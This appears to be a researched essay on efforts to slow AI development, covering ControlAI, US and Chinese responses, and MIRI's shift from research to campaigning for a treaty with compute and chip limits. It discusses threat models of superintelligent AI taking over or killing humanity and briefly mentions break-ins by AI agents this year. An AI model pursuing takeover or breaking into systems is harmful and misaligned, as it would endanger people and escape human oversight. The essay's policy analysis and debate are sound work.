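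ControlAI, a London nonprofit, focuses on lawmakers. Its staff brief members of parliament in person, and its website helps readers write to their representatives. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. This is unusually clear evidence that a campaign won endorsements, but Britain still had no such law in autumn 2026.

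A few people went further. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist from the group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop developing more powerful AI, which it did not do. A hunger strike can attract reporters, but it risks the striker's health and may make the cause look extreme to the officials whom other campaigners are trying to persuade.

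Writing to a representative takes a few minutes and works best when the writer asks for something the representative can do, such as supporting a particular bill. Signing an open letter takes less time, but one more name adds little to a list of 134,000. Someone with a free evening each week could do more by helping a local group arrange meetings with politicians. Nobody has measured how much any of these actions changes the speed of AI development, so the advice is based mainly on experience from other political campaigns.

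US Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI. The moratorium would slow AI companies by limiting their computing power, whether voters supported it because they were worried about superintelligence or about their electricity bills. A coalition that includes both groups is easier to build, but it may settle for cheaper electricity and leave the race between AI companies unchanged.

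### The reply from Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within two days of Amodei's essay. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*), and he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). His allies called the warnings exaggerated or self-serving. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought a divided Congress was unlikely to pass major safety laws before a serious incident, although by December some of its members were drafting rules.

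Trump still held this view on 19 November, when he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that people must manage carefully. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quoted him as opposing any "robust" regulation, while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported the word as "globalist". The difference matters because opposing only global rules would leave him free to accept strict American ones.

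Chinese state media were hostile to Amodei's essay for a different reason. Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models while the two countries discussed safety, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called this an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. A government that expects to stay behind under an agreement has little reason to sign it, though Amodei can argue that a secure lead lets American companies slow down.

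The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and further talks on AI. Weeks later it restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips through data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

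A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. But neither government is likely to agree to a slowdown without some way to find out how fast the other's companies are training new models, which a hotline does not provide.

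## MIRI's two changes of priority, 2013 to 2026

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against both regulating AI and abandoning it. MIRI, the institute he co-founded, made technical research its top priority in 2013 and spent most of a decade on it. In 2024 MIRI ranked that research below policy and communication, and it now campaigns for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

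### Mathematics first

In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that 12 years of movement-building had attracted enough supporters and potential researchers, and that the Institute would now spend much more of its money on research. The Institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and handed its rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. It also agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse it with Singularity University. When MIRI (2013) announced the new name, it said that researchers could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded partisan. Most of the money from the sale went into a fund for Friendly AI researchers, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013).

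MIRI (2013) gave two reasons in that year's strategy for doing less outreach. It was unclear whether more outreach would achieve much, and research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with the prestige of their universities behind them.

MIRI also had to decide which research to fund. Muehlhauser's 2012 list had put strategy before direct work, but few people could do good strategic research, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis was unwritten. Friendly AI research had the same difficulty where the problems were philosophical and nobody could state them precisely. But a mathematician could quickly understand a well-stated mathematical problem and work on it without caring about AI risk. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

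A workshop with four participants in November 2012 shows what kind of research this was. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent formal system able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to reason about its own reasoning. The participants found a partial way round it, in which a system gives each sentence φ a probability P(φ) and follows this rule:

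if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

If a sentence's probability lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does. Suppose a sentence G is true exactly when its own probability is below one half. If P(G) were 0.3, the system would be certain that P(G) was below one half, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were 0.7, the system would be certain that G was false, so P(G) would have to be 0. A value of exactly one half avoids the contradiction, because the system can then be certain that P(G) is very close to one half without being certain whether it is below it.

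The proof was new mathematics, but it showed only that such probabilities exist and gave no practical way to calculate them. MIRI expected further workshops to cost about $5,000 each, so they were a cheap way to find out who could do the work before hiring anyone. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem of Friendliness on its own, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". Karnofsky had advised donors against supporting the Institute the year before. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

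### Private research

In 2014 MIRI published its first research agenda, on what it called agent foundations. The agenda covered how to design AI systems that reason reliably and tolerate errors, and how such systems could learn what to value. In 2017 MIRI began a second programme that involved more engineering. In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI said it would no longer publish new results by default and appealed for software engineers to join.

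MIRI kept results private because it feared that publishing them would speed up progress towards superintelligence. That was a reasonable worry about research into how intelligent systems work. But MIRI had chosen mathematics partly because outsiders could easily start working on it, and they could not build on unpublished results. Donors also had less evidence of what they were paying for.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's chief executive, wrote that the programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee still called the agent foundations work a clear success, because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of how AI agents might behave. The employee thought a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 had been worth trying but had produced essentially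 nothing. Outsiders cannot check what the unpublished work achieved, but MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster.

### From despair to a public appeal

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Humanity was not going to solve alignment, he wrote, so people should aim to improve the odds of survival even if they expected to fail. Because of the date, readers argued about how seriously he meant it, but his pessimism was real. He proposed to measure dignity by the odds, which for a probability of survival p are p ÷ (1 − p):

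dignity gained = log₂(new odds ÷ old odds)

Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% gains about one unit, while raising it from 50% to 51% gains only 0.06. The formula does not change which of two actions is better, since whatever raises the chance more also raises the odds more. It is used to encourage people who expect to fail, by letting them count small improvements as achievements.

A year later Yudkowsky addressed the general public in "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", an article published by *TIME* in March 2023. He asked for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to close the large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and set a limit on computing power that would fall as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote,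 others should be willing to destroy it with an air strike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky answered that he meant states enforcing a treaty, and that individual violence would achieve nothing.

Harlan Stewart, of MIRI's communications team, reported that the article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and led to a question at a White House briefing.

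### The strategy of 2024

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. His argument went roughly like this:

1. Companies may soon build AI that is smarter than people. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate for AGI was nine years away.
2. Alignment research is very unlikely to be ready in time, and people will probably not survive a superintelligence that nobody knows how to align.
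3. People therefore need more time, which no country can secure alone because companies elsewhere would carry on.
4. An international agreement to halt development is very unlikely to save humanity, but every other known plan is even less likely to.
5. MIRI should therefore work mainly towards an agreement.

The fourth step had changed most. Until 2023, MIRI thought a treaty would be so difficult to achieve that it placed more hope in a technical solution, despite the lack of progress on one. Then officials and the public responded more seriously to ChatGPT and to Yudkowsky's warnings than MIRI had expected. At a Senate forum on AI in December 2023, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests, including Bourgon, how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

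Even if the fourth step is true, the fifth does not quite follow, because the plan most likely to succeed may not be the one that a small group of mathematicians and programmers can help most. One of Bourgon's colleagues dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength and that technical evidence might persuade companies and government scientists sooner than a public campaign would produce strict laws. A reader on the EA Forum feared that MIRI would fail at politics and also discourage people from doing technical work.

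In May, MIRI said its communications strategy aimed to convince major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Gretta Duleba, who managed the communications team, wanted to reach policymakers, their advisers and the public. People had told her to be more diplomatic, but she thought other groups were already doing that. She also thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that everyone, including their own children, would otherwise die. In the meantime, MIRI asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI projects quickly if they later decided to.

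MIRI needed new staff for the new work. Roko, a forum user who had read MIRI's tax filing, put its payroll at 11 people and its assets at about $20 million at the end of 2022. The communications team had two people at the start of 2024 and hired three more that spring. Much of what they wrote went unpublished for a long time, and the new website missed its launch dates. Howe admitted in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published.

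In its 2024 year-end update, MIRI reported that it had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024. It had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, so it dropped its plan for a fundraiser. By the end of 2025, its communications team had about seven people. MIRI had spent about $7.1 million that year, less than a tenth of what the political group Leading the Future reportedly had when it began its campaign against state AI laws. MIRI expected its reserves to fall to $10 million and planned to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it asked donors for $6 million to restore two years of reserves.

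### The book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Engineers train a model until it performs well rather than writing its goals into code, so they cannot choose or reliably check what it ends up pursuing. In their view, a system far more capable than people would kill them if it wanted resources for something else, even if it did not hate them.

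The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its supporters included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. MIRI reported that millions of people had watched interviews with the book's writers, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. MIRI made these claims while raising money, and acknowledged that it was too early to be confident about the book's effect.

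### What the treaty would require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote MIRI's draft of the agreement it wanted. The United States and China would lead it through a joint council and bring in as many other countries as possible. Its main provisions are:

- Training: nobody may use more than 10^24 operations to train a new model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are free.
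- Chips: governments find existing AI chips, track new ones, and put any group of more than 16 high-end chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Research: countries ban work that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to verify. Inspectors interview researchers, and whistleblowers report violations.
- Enforcement: members begin with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions, and may disrupt a project if these fail.

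The limit on training is strict, at a tenth of the threshold in the European AI Act and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow, though people could go on using existing models like it. The limit on chips supports the limit on training, because someone with a small unmonitored group of chips could easily cross the lower threshold of 10^22 operations but would need a long time to cross the upper one of 10^24. Sixteen chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and almost two years to reach the upper one.

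The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have solved problems for years and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and creating powers that governments could abuse. They argue that the present course also carries a greater risk of abuse of power, because a company that managed to control a superintelligence might leave that control to ten people or fewer.

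In 2024 MIRI said it would not invest in protests, and asked supporters to talk to friends and family and to vote with AI risk in mind. By August 2026 it was asking readers to tell their representatives that they wanted an international pause, and to pledge to march in Washington. According to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the book's website, the march will take place only if 100,000 people pledge to attend, because a small march could suggest that few people care.

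### The arguments of 2001

Yudkowsky's arguments against regulation and relinquishment in *Creating Friendly AI* are a good test of the treaty because he supports it.

| Argument in 2001 | MIRI's present position | How the argument stands |
|---|---|---|
| AI should come before nanotechnology, which is more dangerous | Superintelligence is the greatest danger, and might invent such weapons itself | MIRI no longer accepts the premise |
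| The leading projects have the people most likely to solve Friendliness | Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence | MIRI no longer accepts the premise |
| Officials would enforce a mistaken theory of Friendliness | Inspectors would mainly check chips and training runs | Answered until someone wants to lift the ban |
| A ban would leave less careful projects in the lead | The ban would cover every country, and careful projects are deadly too | Answered if enforcement works |
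| Growing computing power would let ever smaller groups build AI | Governments would track chips and restrict research | Still counts against a treaty |
| People united enough to give up AI could give up nuclear weapons first | Two powerful countries could lead, and bring in or restrain the rest | Still counts against a treaty |
| A campaign for a law may achieve nothing until it has enough votes | Countries could begin with smaller steps, such as an off-switch | Partly answered |

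The changed view of alignment explains most of the change in priority. In Yudkowsky's 2001 example, a long shot at avoiding all danger was much worse than accepting a 20% risk, because failure raised the risk to 90%. If going ahead with AI also carries a 90% risk, the long shot becomes the better choice, because its failure no longer makes things worse. The changed view of alignment also removes much of the reason to worry about who leads the race.

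The objection about mistaken theories applies again when the treaty ends. An inspector can count chips without understanding alignment, but somebody must eventually decide that a theory of alignment is good enough. Yudkowsky did not trust officials to do that in 2001, and Bourgon acknowledged that regulators might find it hard to recognise when it was safe to proceed. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer that people first increase human intelligence, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to the more intelligent people who result, though that could take much longer than the treaty lasts.

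Better training methods are a problem even if every government obeys the treaty, because they reduce the computing a model needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train would take only 10^22 about 4.2 years later, so anyone could train it without approval. A single invention can also save years at once, as the transformer did by making training about seven times as efficient. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, although Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes monitoring easier, though an idea is still much easier to hide than a data centre.

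Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear weapons also still has force. Countries have agreed to limit these weapons, but nine countries have them, and by MIRI's account one superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone. MIRI can answer that a nuclear weapon protects its owner, whereas a superintelligence would kill its makers too, so no government would gain by cheating. But a government would agree only if it accepted MIRI's view of alignment. One that expected to control a superintelligence would have a very strong reason to cheat, and an even stronger one if its rivals had stopped.

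### Is MIRI too sure?

Clara Collier reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, and a critic quoted her in the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. She pointed out that Yudkowsky had once imagined programmers writing AI by hand and had doubted neural networks for years. Modern AI works quite differently, yet he and Soares reached the same conclusion. She thought the difference might even count against their conclusion, because today's models learn from human writing, which contains human values.

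Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, replied that the argument had never depended on the type of AI. In his account, Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to give a very powerful system the right goals even if people understood all its parts, and it is harder now that they don't. He compared Yudkowsky's position to predicting that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human player, which anyone can do without being able to predict its moves. This comparison shows how someone can be wrong about details and right about the outcome. But Stockfish's programmers built it to win, and the critics dispute whether a superintelligence would be humanity's opponent. One critic complained that Sabien was defending the claim that AI will be hard to make safe, while the book makes the much stronger claim that it will kill everyone.

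Other critics think alignment research is going better than MIRI allows. Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, wrote in January 2026 that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. The Anthropic study in which AI agents reduced ten faults in language models gives this view some support. Companies hope that such agents will do much of the remaining research. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to do this research may not solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones may already be too dangerous to trust. In *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, Soares compared safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans, which make the laboratory safer but don't make the potion work. He said that today's models are safe because an attempt to destroy humanity would fail.

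If Soares is right, good behaviour by today's models is little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, and their bad behaviour is weaker evidence too. He still counts this year's break-ins by AI agents as signs of the danger. Both sides are extrapolating from systems much weaker than the ones they disagree about.

Few researchers who worry about AI share MIRI's near-certainty. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said nobody yet had a plan to align superintelligence (quoted in Common Dreams, *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*). Paul Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He wants companies to slow down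 now, but thinks shutting AI down is harder than it sounds.

When Exame asked Soares how certain the book's title was, he said to read it like a warning that everyone will die if a bus goes over a cliff. A tree might catch the bus, he said, but the driver should stop before anyone argues about the odds. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify the treaty. This makes MIRI's case depend less on certainty, but it makes the treaty's downsides matter more. If the risk without a treaty is 95%, almost any alternative is better, but if it is 10%, a treaty that brings a serious risk of war or lasting dictatorship could do more harm than good.

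The benefits people would give up also matter more in that case. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argued that a ban could deprive people of AI that would help them develop vaccines, deflect asteroids or prevent famine. Bostrom and Yudkowsky once gave a similar reason for wanting superintelligence early. MIRI's draft would allow specialised AI for such work, and MIRI still thinks it would be a tragedy never to build superintelligence. But a specialised system may not do everything a more general one could, and after a halt of several decades, the benefits of superintelligence would come too late for many people alive now.

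Opinions differed on whether governments would sign. The American and Chinese governments have started to discuss AI safety, but Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of his article for *Foreign Affairs*, saw little hope at present of a binding treaty between them on the pace of AI. He recommended an international body to set technical standards, which he thought realistic in the short term. Miotti, who leads ControlAI, was more hopeful in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He cited a bill to prohibit superintelligence that Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament on 8 September 2026, and similar legislation that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced in the United States. Soares told Exame that there were not decades left to negotiate, but that countries often reach agreements quickly in a crisis.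 He compared advanced chips to the material for nuclear weapons, and thought an agreement between the United States and China to monitor them would be enough to stop any other country or company from going ahead alone.
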